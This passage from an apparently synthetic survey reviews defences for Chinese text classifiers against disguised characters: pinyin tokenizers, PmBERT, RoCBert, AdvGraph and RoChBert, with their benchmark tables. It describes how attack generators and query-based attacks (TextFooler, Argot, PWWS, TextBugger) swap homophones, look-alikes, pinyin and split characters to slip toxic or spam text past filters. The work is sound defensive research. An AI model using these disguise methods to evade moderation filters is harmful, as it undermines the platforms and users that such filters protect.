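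More surprisingly, the third row shows that spelling out the sound gave no protection when the index was included, and the model did worse than with plain characters at most of the noise rates. A likely reason is that a wrong character changes the index, which splits a whole-word token into pieces that the model has rarely seen together.

Si, Zhang and colleagues (2021) had found this weakness in *SHUOWEN-JIEZI*, an earlier version of the same work, in an experiment that put errors into both the training and the test data. With 60% of the characters replaced by homophones, the pinyin tokenizer with an index scored 45.10% on OCNLI and the character tokenizer 44.80%. The Wubi tokenizer did much better on errors of shape, scoring 64.80% against the character tokenizer's 46.00% when 60% of the characters were replaced by others that shared a component with them. Si and colleagues suggest that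 the model can learn more from shared components because a component tends to keep its meaning across characters, while a syllable does not. Since the training data had errors of the same kind, the result does not show how the tokenizer would handle look-alikes without such training.

### What exact invariance costs

A model that cannot distinguish homophones is unaffected by wrong ones, but it also loses distinctions that writers of Chinese rely on. "He comes back" and "she comes back" are the same input to it, because 他 ("he") and 她 ("she") sound the same in Mandarin. Speakers get by without the difference, but in a written story about a husband and wife, these characters may be the only indication of who did what. The model also cannot distinguish the mocking 砖家 from its homophone 专家 ("expert"). That might help a filter, but a program meant to detect sarcasm would lose its best clue.

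On clean text, the version without an index scored close to the character tokenizer. It was 0.8 points lower on TNEWS and 0.5 lower on OCNLI, but 0.5 higher on C3. In most cases, context is evidently enough to tell apart characters that sound the same, since most Chinese words have two or more characters and far fewer words than characters share a pronunciation.

Losses may be larger than these averages on tasks where the written form matters. A model can sort headlines by subject without knowing whether a person is a man or a woman. CLUEWSC, in which a model decides whether a pronoun refers to a given noun, is a more suitable test, but Si and colleagues report scores on it only for the version with an index. They also tested only tasks in which a model chooses or marks an answer. A model that writes text would have to turn *tā#* back into a character, and without an index the code can stand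 for more than one.

The codes keep the tone, so they protect only against swaps between characters that match in both syllable and tone. 科 (kē) and 克 (kè) still become different tokens, as do 于 (yú) and 与 (yǔ), the pair mistyped in the Weibo post about Yi Jianlian. The flat rows in the experiment imply that the artificial homophones always matched in tone. Dropping the tone from the codes would extend the protection to these errors, but it would also merge many more characters. It would still not protect against look-alikes or split characters such as 禾斗匕匕. On real speech-recognition errors, which READIN collected from human speakers, the indexed pinyin tokenizer had only a slight lead.

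Si and colleagues also tried codes without linguistic content. In one version, they replaced each character with a random five-digit number before the algorithm built its vocabulary. Averaged over seven clean tests, this model scored 69.95%, compared with 70.16% for the pinyin model with an index. Knowledge of pronunciation therefore explains little of the method's accuracy on clean text, but it matters for robustness because the code determines which characters the model treats as the same.

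### Pretraining with pinyin and homophones

Wang, Xu and Shang (2023), in *Exploring the Usage of Chinese Pinyin in Pretraining*, tried giving the model both the character and its pinyin so that it could learn when not to rely on the character. They work at Huawei and had speech recognition and pinyin typing in mind. In one of their examples, a user tells a voice assistant 拨打电话 ("make a call"). If the recogniser replaces 拨 with 播 ("broadcast"), which is also pronounced *bō*, the assistant may try to play something.

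Their model, PmBERT, is a BERT that adds a pinyin embedding to each character embedding. The pinyin has no tone. What sets the model apart from ChineseBERT is its pretraining, which includes several kinds of exercise:

- Usually the program hides a character together with its pinyin, and the model has to restore both from the context.
- Sometimes it hides only the character, so the model can work out the answer from the context and the sound.
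- Sometimes it hides only the pinyin, and the model infers the sound from the character.
- In other places it replaces a character with one that has the same pinyin, and the model has to restore the original. Common characters are likelier replacements, as in the homophone training of Li, Xue and colleagues in 2018.

The last exercise, which ChineseBERT lacked, gives the model 克比 in a text about basketball and rewards it for answering 科比. Wang and colleagues also found that hiding 15% of the text, as BERT does, was too little for linking characters with sounds, and they recommend 40% to 50%.

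For the main test they replaced 20% of the characters in four datasets with sound-alikes. Two of the tasks were to find names in text, one was to recognise what a user of a dialogue system wants, and one was to sort news. The replacements came mostly from a list of real speech-recognition confusions, compiled from 8 million annotated transcripts, rather than from the list used in pretraining. The errors were therefore plausible, but the program placed them at random and made far more of them than a good recogniser would. The table gives the average F1 on these four datasets and, in the last column, the F1 for correcting spelling errors in SIGHAN15, a collection of errors from essays by foreign learners.

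| Model | 20% sound-alikes | Learners' errors corrected |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 68.7 | 74.3 |
| BERT, pinyin added only at fine-tuning (best version) | 74.1 | 76.1 |
| ChineseBERT | 79.4 | 75.4 |
| PmBERT | 79.6 | 78.9 |

PmBERT scored almost 11 points higher than BERT on the altered text. The gain ranged from 6 points on a small set of Weibo posts to 20 on a large set of news sentences. On clean text, PmBERT averaged 86.0, against 86.2 for BERT.

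ChineseBERT did nearly as well without any training on homophones. This is hard to reconcile with the tests in *RoChBert*, where glyph and pinyin input alone added very little robustness. The type of test probably explains much of the difference. Replacing random characters with sound-alikes is the most favourable case for a model with pinyin input, because most of the important words survive and the pinyin of a changed character is often still correct. An attack that queries the model targets the important words and need not preserve their sound.

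On the real learners' errors in SIGHAN15, ChineseBERT scored only one point higher than BERT, while PmBERT scored more than four points higher. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that ChineseBERT contains information about sound but makes little use of it to correct errors. However, PmBERT's pretraining included a task very close to spelling correction, so part of its lead may be specific to that task. *A Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis Study for Chinese Spelling Check* concludes that the SIGHAN datasets cannot reliably measure how good a model is.

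Adding tones made PmBERT less robust, lowering its average score on the altered text from 79.6 to 74.6. Splitting each syllable into its opening consonant and the rest also lowered the score. Wang and colleagues explain that robustness requires a less precise description of sound, because the more precisely the pinyin identifies a character, the less a wrong character has in common with the right one. ChineseBERT, by contrast, included tones to keep meanings apart.

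Another comparison by Wang and colleagues suggests that much of the protection did not depend on pinyin input. They pretrained a model to restore characters that they had replaced with homophones, but gave it no pinyin. It averaged 76.0 on the altered text, about two thirds of the way from BERT's average to PmBERT's. The translation experiments of 2018 had suggested the same.

Fine-tuning on sound-alikes also let an ordinary BERT nearly match PmBERT on requests to a dialogue system. In the main test, BERT scored 80.6 on these requests and PmBERT scored 88.2. When Wang and colleagues put sound-alikes into 20% of the fine-tuning data as well, the scores rose to 93.1 and 93.4. PmBERT still scored five points higher on the news sentences. When half of all characters were wrong, it scored above 90 on both the requests and the news sentences, while BERT scored 73 and 79.

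## Pretraining on synthetic attacks: RoCBert, 2022

PmBERT's training used only one kind of change, replacing a character with another that sounds the same. In 2022, Su and colleagues had already pretrained RoCBert on sentences that a program had disguised in many different ways, much as people do to get past a filter. Pretraining needs no labels, so the program can supply as many examples as needed. If the method works, anyone can fine-tune the model on clean examples of a task and get a classifier that already handles disguised text, whereas TextShield's classifiers had to be trained separately for each task.

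### Generating disguised sentences

The program can replace a character with a sound-alike, a look-alike, a synonym or its pinyin, or split it into components. It can also insert, delete or swap characters, or substitute a similar-looking symbol from elsewhere in Unicode.

For a sentence of n characters, the program first draws a random number ε from a normal distribution:

mean of ε = max(1, 0.15 × n), standard deviation = 1

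The program rounds ε to the nearest whole number and attacks that many characters, with a minimum of one and a maximum of n. This averages about 15% of the characters. The program favors characters in informative words, so in the sentence about Kobe it should be more likely to attack the name than the particle 的.

Each chosen character then goes through one or more changes in a row. The probability of exactly k changes is

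P(k) = q(1 − q)^(k−1), with q = 0.7

This gives a 70% chance of a single change, 21% for two, 6.3% for three and 2.7% for more. Two changes in a row might turn 比 into *bi* and then into *b1*.

For a sentence of 20 characters, the mean of ε is 3. The program attacks three characters in 38% of cases, two in 24%, four in 24%, one in 7%, and five or more in 7%. If it attacks three, the chance that each receives only one change is 0.7³, or 34%. About two thirds of such sentences therefore contain at least one chained disguise, and the average number of changes is 3 ÷ 0.7, or 4.3.

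This is far more damage than typing causes, since a mistyped sentence rarely contains more than one error. The focus on informative words and the chains also resemble evasion more than accident, although the program does not target a particular filter.

### Adding sound and shape in one layer

Like ChineseBERT, RoCBert receives a glyph vector and a phonetic vector for each character. An image-recognition network produces the glyph vector from a picture of the character. The phonetic vector is the sum of learned vectors for the letters of the pinyin, so *bi* and *b1* still share the vector for *b*.

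A sum ignores the order of the letters, so *an* and *na* have the same sum. Su and colleagues accept this because Mandarin has so few syllables that the letters usually identify the right one even without their order.

ChineseBERT mixes the three kinds of information before the first layer of the encoder. RoCBert adds sound and shape later, at layer 1 in the base version and layer 3 in the large one, counting the input as layer 0. By then, each character's vector contains some information about its neighbours. The model can use this context to weight the character itself, its sound and its shape. For example, if 克比 appears in a text about basketball, the model could give more weight to the sound of 克.

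### The contrastive loss

RoCBert is pretrained on two tasks at once. The first is predicting hidden characters, as in BERT. The second is contrastive learning, which moves the representations of a sentence and its disguised version closer together and those of non-matching texts further apart.

The program processes sentences in groups called batches. For each original sentence i, the model has to pick out its disguised version i′ from all the disguised sentences in the batch:

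loss(i) = −log [ exp(s(i, i′) / τ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(s(i, j′) / τ) ]

Here s is the cosine similarity of two sentence vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The sum runs over every disguised sentence j′ in the batch. The small constant τ, called the temperature, magnifies differences in similarity.

Suppose a batch has only two sentences. A is the sentence about Kobe, B says that Paris is the capital of France, and their disguised versions are A′ and B′. Early in training the similarities might be as follows (the numbers are invented):

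| | A′ | B′ |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| B | 0.76 | 0.75 |

With τ = 0.01, the fraction for A is e⁸⁰ ÷ (e⁸⁰ + e⁷⁸), or 0.88, and the loss is 0.13. B's vector is slightly closer to the wrong disguised sentence, so its fraction is e⁷⁵ ÷ (e⁷⁶ + e⁷⁵), or 0.27, and its loss is 1.31. The average loss is 0.72, nearly all of it due to B. If training raises the similarity of B and B′ to 0.80 and leaves the rest unchanged, the loss for B falls to 0.02.

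The formula printed in the RoCBert paper has a different denominator, which uses the similarity of the original sentence to the other originals in the batch and, read literally, also to itself. In the example, the similarity of A to itself is always 1, so the loss for A would be about 20 even though A′ is already its closest match among the disguised sentences. This loss would still pull A′ towards A, but it would not push A away from B′.

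This is probably a slip in the notation. A version of the code in an open-source library, MindNLP's *roc_bert*, compares each original with every disguised sentence in the batch, as in the formula above. It does so once for the original with some characters hidden and once for the intact original, and averages the two losses. It multiplies similarities by 100, which corresponds to τ = 0.01, and adds the result to the loss for guessing hidden characters. (The MindNLP code has a mistake of its own, because it multiplies the lengths of the vectors where it should compare their directions. It is therefore evidence only for which sentences the loss compares.)

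### Results on five tasks

Su and colleagues compared RoCBert with five other pretrained encoders, including ChineseBERT. They fine-tuned each model without disguised examples and tested it on five tasks:

- ChnSentiCorp: decide whether a customer review is positive or negative.
- TNEWS: sort news headlines by subject.
- AFQMC: decide whether two questions to a financial service mean the same.
- CSL: decide whether a set of keywords belongs to a scientific abstract.
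- CMNLI: decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

They used three attacks. One was the generator from RoCBert's own pretraining, which makes its changes without querying the classifier. The other two, Argot and their Chinese version of TextFooler, do query it. The table gives accuracy in percent for the base versions of ChineseBERT and RoCBert, in that order in each cell.

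| Task | Clean | Own generator | TextFooler | Argot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChnSentiCorp | 91.01 / 91.45 | 60.07 / 81.62 | 65.73 / 83.11 | 47.78 / 68.40 |
| TNEWS | 57.65 / 58.64 | 55.74 / 57.14 | 51.01 / 52.05 | 50.27 / 52.21 |
| AFQMC | 73.77 / 75.48 | 72.59 / 74.11 | 57.92 / 62.95 | 52.41 / 62.16 |
| CSL | 81.77 / 83.83 | 78.69 / 82.56 | 61.27 / 69.29 | 53.79 / 63.07 |
| CMNLI | 81.42 / 81.27 | 72.27 / 74.14 | 52.85 / 59.95 | 47.15 / 55.17 |

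RoCBert had the highest accuracy under every attack on every task. On clean text, it was still the most accurate model on four tasks and was about one point behind the best model on CMNLI.

RoCBert's lead over ChineseBERT under attack is largest on the reviews, at 17 to 22 points, and Argot's success rate there falls from just under half to about a quarter. On the other tasks the lead is only 1 to 10 points, and on headlines it never exceeds 2.

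It is also strange that the generator lowered ChineseBERT's accuracy by 31 points on reviews but by only 1 to 9 points on the other tasks. The gap seems too large to be explained just by the fact that the generator tends to alter informative words, even though a review's verdict may depend on a few of them.

#### How much of this is transfer

RoCBert was trained on the output of the first attack, its own generator, throughout pretraining, so good results against it show that the model learned what it was trained on. Only TextFooler and Argot test whether the protection carries over to attacks that were not used in training. On every task except the reviews, RoCBert's lead over ChineseBERT is larger under Argot than under its own generator, so its success does not depend on being tested with the attack it was trained on. Its lead is smaller under the generator because that attack did less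 harm to the other models, which left less room for improvement.

Even these two attacks, TextFooler and Argot, are only partly new to RoCBert. Its generator uses synonyms, as TextFooler does, and makes all five of Argot's kinds of change. The attacks differ from the generator in how they choose the words and the replacements. The results are therefore good evidence that RoCBert can handle the kinds of disguise it was trained on when the words and replacements are chosen differently, but they are little evidence of how it would handle a disguise that the generator cannot produce.

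#### ChineseBERT under attack

In the tests on headlines, information about sound and shape seems to help a lot, even when a model was never trained on disguised text. ChineseBERT, which has this information, scored 50.27% under Argot, while MacBERT, the best of the four models without it, scored 41.94%.

On the other tasks the benefit was small or absent. Under Argot, ChineseBERT beat the best model without sound and shape input by 1.2 points on AFQMC, 0.1 on CSL and 1.6 on CMNLI. Under TextFooler, it scored 61.27% on CSL, below the 63.54% of Ernie-gram, which lacks such input. The CSL results do not fit Su and colleagues' ranking of ChineseBERT as second under attack, which they take as support for using sound and shape.

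RoCBert's advantage over the models that don't use the sound and shape of characters is steadier. Under the Argot attack, it scored 9 to 11 points higher than the best of them on headlines, AFQMC, CSL and CMNLI.

### Real toxic posts

Su and colleagues also tested the models on toxic posts that people had disguised themselves. This is the closest their experiments come to the question of whether protection learned from artificial noise holds against human disguises. RoCBert was again the best model, but by a much smaller margin:

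| Model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChineseBERT, base | 85.52 | 87.29 | 81.36 |
| Ernie-gram, base | 85.94 | 87.43 | 81.38 |
| RoCBert, base | 87.10 | 89.26 | 83.14 |
| Ernie-gram, large | 87.30 | 88.96 | 82.57 |
| RoCBert, large | 88.49 | 90.36 | 84.25 |

Precision is the share of flagged posts that were toxic, and recall is the share of toxic posts that the model flagged. The base RoCBert caught 83 of every 100 toxic posts, compared with 81 for its best competitor of the same size. Using a bigger ordinary model gives about the same improvement, since the large Ernie-gram was slightly more accurate than the base RoCBert.

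Su and colleagues attribute the small margin to the training data for this task, which already contained disguised posts, so every model could learn from them during fine-tuning. In the five other tasks, only RoCBert had been trained on disguised text. The small margin therefore does not mean that RoCBert's protection fails on human disguises.

The experiment therefore measures what synthetic pretraining adds when real examples are already available, a little over one point of accuracy. That gain is the relevant figure for a company that already collects and labels disguised posts, but a new filter without such data might benefit more. A more direct test of transfer would fine-tune every model on undisguised posts and test it on disguised ones.

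### The contribution of each part

To find out which parts of RoCBert matter, Su and colleagues pretrained variants of the model for one pass over a million texts each, then tested them on headlines. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Variant | Clean | Own generator | TextFooler | Argot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full design | 55.38 | 52.23 | 47.72 | 44.59 |
| Only guessing hidden characters | 54.63 | 48.58 | 38.63 | 33.75 |
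| Only the contrastive loss | 54.97 | 50.73 | 41.80 | 39.25 |
| Pinyin cut into frequent letter sequences | 55.40 | 48.64 | 38.19 | 35.67 |
| No glyph vectors | 53.35 | 51.20 | 45.45 | 41.86 |
| Glyph vectors without separate training | 53.29 | 51.18 | 44.42 | 40.08 |
| No phonetic vectors | 54.71 | 51.18 | 46.02 | 42.08 |
| All vectors joined at the input | 55.13 | 52.14 | 46.69 | 43.84 |

The two training tasks work best together. Without the contrastive loss, accuracy under the Argot attack falls by almost 11 points, even though the model still receives the glyph and phonetic vectors. Removing either set of vectors lowers accuracy by less than 3 points. Training on disguised sentences appears to matter more than the extra input, as in the translation experiments of 2018 and the later work on PmBERT.

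However, the short training may exaggerate the difference. ChineseBERT also learned only by guessing hidden text, and after full pretraining it came within 2 points of RoCBert on the same task under the same attack. A model that isn't trained on disguised text may need far more text to learn to use sound and shape.

The way the tokenizer handles pinyin has an unexpectedly large effect. One variant split pinyin and other non-Chinese text into frequent letter sequences that a standard algorithm had collected from clean text. It matched the full design on clean headlines but scored 9 points lower under Argot. A single altered letter can break up a familiar sequence, leaving the model with pieces it has seldom seen. Reading the letters one at a time avoids this. A small network that also accounts for letter order scored 41.44% under Argot, worse than adding up the letters' vectors.

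Glyph vectors help only if the image network is trained separately before the main pretraining. Without that step, the model did slightly worse than with no glyphs at all, presumably because the main pretraining is a poor way to learn what characters look like. A similar step for the phonetic vectors brought no benefit, with accuracy under Argot at 43.56% with it and 44.59% without it.

Where sound and shape enter the encoder matters less. Adding them at layer 10 instead of layer 1 lowered the score under Argot by about 1 point, and joining all vectors at the input, as ChineseBERT does, lowered it by less than 1. The ranking of these variants is uncertain because the differences are small and come from a single task.

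#### How much noise to use

Su and colleagues also varied the generator, attacking between 5% and 25% of the characters, and found 15% the best compromise. Letting the share vary around 15% worked better than keeping it constant. Choosing characters without regard to how informative their words are made the model considerably less robust, which supports placing artificial errors where an attacker would put them.

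They then replaced the generator with SimCSE, a general method of contrastive learning. SimCSE passes the same sentence through the network twice, randomly switching off different parts each time, and uses the two slightly different vectors as the matching pair. This rarely helped under attack, so learning to ignore random disturbances inside the network evidently does not teach a model that *kebi* means 科比.

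### Spell-checking and adversarial training

Su and colleagues compared RoCBert with two defences that work with any encoder. For each task, they took the competing model that did best on clean text and either put a spelling corrector in front of it or added attacked examples to its fine-tuning data.

The spelling corrector helped only marginally, and on CMNLI it lowered accuracy under the generator's attack. This is probably because it had learned to correct ordinary misspellings and handled disguised text badly, so its wrong corrections added new errors to the classifier's input. The correctors in the TextShield experiments also helped little.

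Adversarial training helped much more. RoCBert without it was about as robust as the competing models that had it, and sometimes more robust. Adding the same training to RoCBert improved it further, so its pretraining and adversarial training can complement each other.

The RoCBert paper points out that the comparison favours adversarial training, because its training examples come from the same attack as the test, while RoCBert does not know the attack in advance. This is true for TextFooler and Argot, but in the test with the paper's own attack generator, both RoCBert and the adversarially trained models had already seen the attack. Adversarial training has to be repeated for every task and every new attack. RoCBert's pretraining happens only once, but it takes a lot of compute and fixes the kinds of disguise the model is trained on.

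### The public model and a later test

RoCBert is freely available. Su and colleagues published it with the test sentence ba黎系□国的首都, in which the model has to fill the gap. The sentence disguises "Paris is the capital of France" by replacing the first character of 巴黎 ("Paris") with *ba*, and 是 ("is") with its Cantonese equivalent, 系.

The public version of RoCBert differs from the one in the paper. According to its settings file on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, it joins the character, glyph and phonetic vectors at the input instead of adding sound and shape at a later layer. Its vocabulary also has 21,128 tokens, compared with 16,224 in the paper. The first difference should not matter much, since joining the vectors at the input lowered scores by about 1 point at most in the experiments on headlines.

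An independent test produced a much less favourable result. Feng, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Mistakes*, fine-tuned several encoders on clean data. They then disguised the test sets with a program modelled on RoCBert's generator, including its 15% rule, which should have suited RoCBert. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after the disguise. IFLYTEK contains long descriptions of phone apps, and COLD tests the detection of offensive language.

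| Task | BERT | ChineseBERT | RoCBert |
|---|---|---|---|
| TNEWS | 66.6 → 65.4 | 67.0 → 65.6 | 66.7 → 63.7 |
| AFQMC | 75.1 → 72.4 | 73.7 → 70.5 | 69.0 → 69.0 |
| CMNLI | 80.8 → 77.5 | 79.9 → 77.3 | 79.1 → 75.7 |
| IFLYTEK | 58.4 → 56.2 | 57.2 → 54.9 | 43.5 → 39.6 |
| COLD | 93.1 → 80.5 | 93.1 → 80.3 | 90.5 → 79.4 |

RoCBert was less accurate than plain BERT on all five disguised test sets. Its accuracy also fell more on headlines, by 3.0 points compared with 1.2 for BERT. Feng and colleagues conclude that too much emphasis on robustness makes RoCBert perform worse.

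Some of these results suggest a fault in the fine-tuning instead. On AFQMC, RoCBert scored 69.0% both with and without the disguise, and so did Baichuan2-13B, a general language model that Feng and colleagues also tested. A model would get this score if it gave every question pair the same label and that label was correct for 69% of them. RoCBert's score on clean IFLYTEK text, 15 points below BERT's, also suggests that it had not learned the task properly.

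One possible cause is incomplete input to the public model. The model takes three numbers for each character, one for the character itself, one for its shape and one for its sound. If a program supplies only the first, the MindNLP code fills in zeros for the other two without a warning. The model then runs without the shape and sound information it relied on during pretraining. It is unknown whether this happened in the test by Feng and colleagues, and it would not by itself explain a constant answer on AFQMC.

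The results on headlines, CMNLI and COLD look more normal, but even there RoCBert was 1 to 2 points less accurate than BERT on disguised text. Perhaps fine-tuning erases part of the protection, since training on clean examples rewards the model for solving the task but not for keeping the vectors of a sentence and its disguised version close together. Xiong, Qing and colleagues (2024), in *Enhance Robustness of Language Models Against Variation Attack through Graph Integration*, also raise the concern that RoCBert's robustness may not last when it is adapted to a task. In the experiments by Su and colleagues, RoCBert remained more robust than its competitors after fine-tuning on clean text, which suggests that the protection is not lost completely. But the conflicting results make it risky to rely on pretraining alone.

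## Protection added at fine-tuning, 2021 to 2024

Giving another encoder RoCBert's protection would mean repeating the pretraining, which takes a lot of compute. According to *RoChBert*, ChineseBERT is slow to train and use because it looks up the pinyin and picture of every character each time it processes a text. From 2021 on, several groups therefore tried to protect existing models while adapting them to a task. Most used a character graph, a network stored outside the model that links characters that look or sound alike.

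### AdvGraph

*Enhancing Model Robustness By Incorporating Adversarial Knowledge Into Semantic Representation* presents AdvGraph, which several of TextShield's developers built to catch disguises such as 智樟 for 智障 ("idiot"). The character 樟 (zhāng, "camphor tree") looks and sounds like 障 (zhàng). Users had got such texts past the commercial filters of Baidu and Netease.

The graph covers 3,000 common characters. It joins two of them by sound if they have the same pinyin or if removing one letter makes the pinyin the same, as with *zhang* and *zang*. For shape, a small image network turns a picture of each character into a vector h. People labelled 10,000 triplets to train it, each consisting of a character x, a look-alike x⁺ and a dissimilar character x⁻. Training minimises

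loss = max(0, ‖h(x) − h(x⁺)‖² − ‖h(x) − h(x⁻)‖² + α)

The loss is zero when the dissimilar character is farther from x than the look-alike is by at least the margin α. AdvGraph then connects each character to the ten characters with the most similar vectors.

A classifier cannot use the graph directly, so a method called node2vec turns each character's position in it into a vector. The method starts at a character, follows edges at random and records the characters along the way. It treats these walks like sentences and learns a vector f(x) for each character that helps predict its neighbours on the walks, by maximising

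Σ log p(neighbour | f(x))

over all characters and their neighbours. Two characters can end up with similar vectors even if no edge joins them. This is useful because some disguises take two steps. Spammers write 崴 for 微 (wēi), the first character in the Chinese name of WeChat, although the graph has no edge between the two. A likely link is 威 (wēi), which sounds like 微 and forms the lower part of 崴.

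The classifier processes the graph vectors and the ordinary character vectors in separate networks and joins their outputs just before the decision. The graph vectors can be reused for any task, but the networks must be trained for each task. The experiments used the older classifiers TextCNN and BiLSTM rather than a pretrained encoder. The table gives TextCNN's results, in percent, on spam comments from the shopping site Taobao and on film comments.

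| Task and system | Clean accuracy | Users' disguised texts recognised | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam, plain classifier | 92.8 | 63.0 | 76.9 |
| Spam, with spelling corrector | 92.0 | 75.8 | 76.3 |
| Spam, with AdvGraph | 92.8 | 91.6 | 42.1 |
| Film comments, plain classifier | 87.4 | 66.9 | 70.3 |
| Film comments, with spelling corrector | 86.4 | 73.4 | 67.3 |
| Film comments, with AdvGraph | 87.2 | 85.7 | 43.0 |

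AdvGraph adds no disguised examples to the training data, yet the middle column shows that it recovers most of the performance that the plain classifier loses on 2,000 real disguised texts. These texts were all spam or negative comments, so, as with TextShield, the test did not measure false alarms. The last column shows that TextBugger still succeeded against AdvGraph about four times in ten, with the same access and the same limit of four changes as in the TextShield tests.

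### RoChBert

RoChBert is a way of fine-tuning any BERT-style encoder and, despite its name, is not a version of RoCBert. Its developers, at Tsinghua University and Alibaba, started from AdvGraph and found two faults in it. The graph lacked many characters, and its image network gave too much weight to layout. The network placed 微 close to 徵, because both have three parts side by side, but far from 薇, a common disguise for 微, because the grass component on top of 薇 pushes everything else down.

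RoChBert takes candidate character pairs from AdvGraph, Argot and StoneSkipping, an earlier graph for detecting disguised spam. It scores each pair partly by the characters' image vectors and partly by their stroke codes, which are strings of digits with one digit per stroke. The score rises with the length of the longest string that the two codes share. For example, 薇 consists of a three-stroke grass component and all 13 strokes of 微, so its code should contain the entire code of 微.

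The resulting graph has 7,707 characters and 109,706 edges, or about 28 neighbours per character on average. Of these edges, 32,894 mark similar sound and 81,108 mark similar shape. The two counts add up to slightly more than the total, presumably because some pairs are similar in both.

#### Combining the graph with the encoder

RoChBert mixes the two kinds of information more thoroughly than AdvGraph does:

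1. The encoder turns the text into one vector per token.
2. The program looks up the graph vector of each character. These vectors stay fixed, so that training on the task cannot overwrite them.
3. A transformer layer, the building block of BERT, processes the graph vectors, and a further layer compresses the result into a single vector for the whole text.
4. RoChBert attaches a copy of this vector to every token's vector from the encoder. A second transformer layer mixes them before the classifier decides.

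Letters, digits, punctuation and very rare characters have no graph vector, and the compression in step 3 helps with these gaps. The drawback is that RoChBert never directly pairs a character's encoder vector with its graph vector.

#### Training on unfinished attacks

The other half of the method is a form of adversarial training that needs less computation. An attack that queries the model produces several altered texts on the way to a successful one. Suppose a classifier is 97% sure that a review is negative. Replacing one word lowers this to 81%, replacing a second lowers it to 60%, and replacing a third lowers it to 40% and flips the answer (the numbers are invented). Ordinary adversarial training keeps only the final text, while RoChBert keeps all three, each with the label "negative". It stops attacking once it has more altered texts than original training texts, then combines the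 two sets.

If the texts have an average length of L characters and the attack may change at most a share ε of them, each successful attack yields at most L × ε texts. The number of successful attacks needed is therefore

n ≥ size of the training set ÷ (L × ε)

For 9,600 customer reviews averaging 108 characters, with ε = 0.45, this gives at least 198 reviews. RoChBert used more, 1,653 with TextBugger and 2,438 with PWWS, probably because the attacks replace whole words and often succeed early. These are still only 17% and 25% of the training set.

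#### Attack success rates

The tests used PWWS, TextBugger and an attack that picks words at random. All three replaced words with others made of similar-sounding or similar-looking characters, with up to 40 candidates per word. They differed only in how they chose which words to replace and which candidates to use. Each protected model was trained on texts from the same attack it was tested against.

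The table gives attack success rates in percent on the customer reviews, without and with RoChBert. A "limited" attack may change at most 20% of the characters. The two "wwm" models are versions of BERT that learned by guessing whole words, and "ext" means that a model was pretrained on additional text. RoBERTa is a BERT variant with a revised training procedure.

| Encoder | PWWS, limited | PWWS, unlimited | TextBugger, limited | TextBugger, unlimited | Random, unlimited |
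|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 67.7 → 31.6 | 83.6 → 65.2 | 69.3 → 34.9 | 97.5 → 64.5 | 52.8 → 39.5 |
| BERT-wwm | 56.6 → 22.9 | 87.5 → 64.4 | 64.7 → 35.2 | 98.3 → 62.2 | 48.3 → 42.3 |
| BERT-wwm-ext | 42.9 → 24.4 | 72.0 → 62.8 | 53.3 → 31.7 | 92.9 → 65.7 | 57.0 → 38.5 |
| RoBERTa-wwm-ext | 44.1 → 22.7 | 76.5 → 65.9 | 54.2 → 28.6 | 99.8 → 54.2 | 57.6 → 38.6 |
| ChineseBERT, without RoChBert | 41.0 | 79.7 | 42.7 | 93.3 | 54.9 |

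RoChBert roughly halved the success rate of limited PWWS and TextBugger attacks. Limited attacks matter most because readers can still follow the altered text. Among the unprotected models tested, ChineseBERT resisted these attacks best, but on film comments it was about as vulnerable as plain BERT.

Very short texts were harder to protect. In the inference task OCNLI, the second sentence of each pair averages 11 characters. When PWWS attacked that sentence, RoChBert lowered the limited success rate against BERT only from 52.3% to 47.4%, and it made no difference for RoBERTa.

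Against limited attacks, the full design did worse than a simpler combination of the method's two halves, the graph and the extra training texts. On film comments, the graph alone lowered TextBugger's limited success rate against BERT from 60.2% to 50.3%, and the extra training texts alone lowered it to 48.0%. Using both and simply joining the two kinds of vectors lowered it to 19.4%, while the full design with its transformer layers lowered it only to 29.2%. The full design did much better against unlimited attacks, with a success rate of 36.4% compared with 73.2%, but the simpler version had higher clean accuracy (94.15% compared with 92.75%). The simpler version looks like the better choice for a filter that has to catch readable disguises.

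#### The claim of no lost accuracy

According to the summary of the RoChBert paper, the method does not reduce accuracy on clean text. Accuracy was 93.30%, and the success rates of unlimited and limited attacks fell by 59 and 39 points. These figures come from one favourable combination, the BERT-wwm-ext model tested on film comments against the TextBugger attack.

On customer reviews, film comments and news, the claim holds reasonably well, as no model lost much more than one point and several gained. On OCNLI it does not hold. BERT's accuracy fell from 71.57% to 67.76% after training with PWWS, 67.34% with TextBugger and 70.25% with random replacements. All four encoders lost between 2.2 and 4.2 points with PWWS or TextBugger. (These figures are for attacks on the first sentence of each pair.)

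A likely reason is that a single character can decide the answer in this task. If an attack replaces 不 ("not") in a short sentence, the true relation between the two sentences may change, but the altered text keeps its old label. RoChBert is still worth using for this task if attacks are common, because multiplying BERT's clean accuracy by the share of limited TextBugger attacks that fail gives 46% without RoChBert and 51% with it.

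#### An unknown attack with known characters

The developers also trained BERT with TextBugger and tested it against PWWS, which they call an unknown attack. The table gives the limited success rate of PWWS in percent.

| Task | Plain BERT | RoChBert trained with PWWS | RoChBert trained with TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer reviews | 67.7 | 31.6 | 28.1 |
| Film comments | 61.1 | 46.7 | 27.3 |
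| News | 25.6 | 5.1 | 7.0 |
| OCNLI, first sentence | 42.3 | 29.7 | 30.6 |

The protection carries over very well, but the test differs from training only in how the words are chosen. The substitute characters come from the same kinds of similarity in both, so the experiment doesn't test protection against split characters, pinyin or inserted symbols. The RoChBert paper leaves these out and suggests that simple rules can filter most of them.

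Without the 20% limit, some of the protection disappears. RoChBert trained with TextBugger cut that attack's unlimited success rate on news from 58.4% to 9.7%. PWWS still succeeded against this model in 81.1% of cases, as often as against plain BERT. It changed more than 60% of the characters to do so, which probably left few texts readable. Even so, the 9.7% rate is clearly due in large part to training with the same attack.

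### CHANGE

Xiong and colleagues also use a character graph, but their method, CHANGE, gives the encoder actual characters instead of graph vectors. The graph records which characters sound alike, which look alike, and the pinyin of each character.

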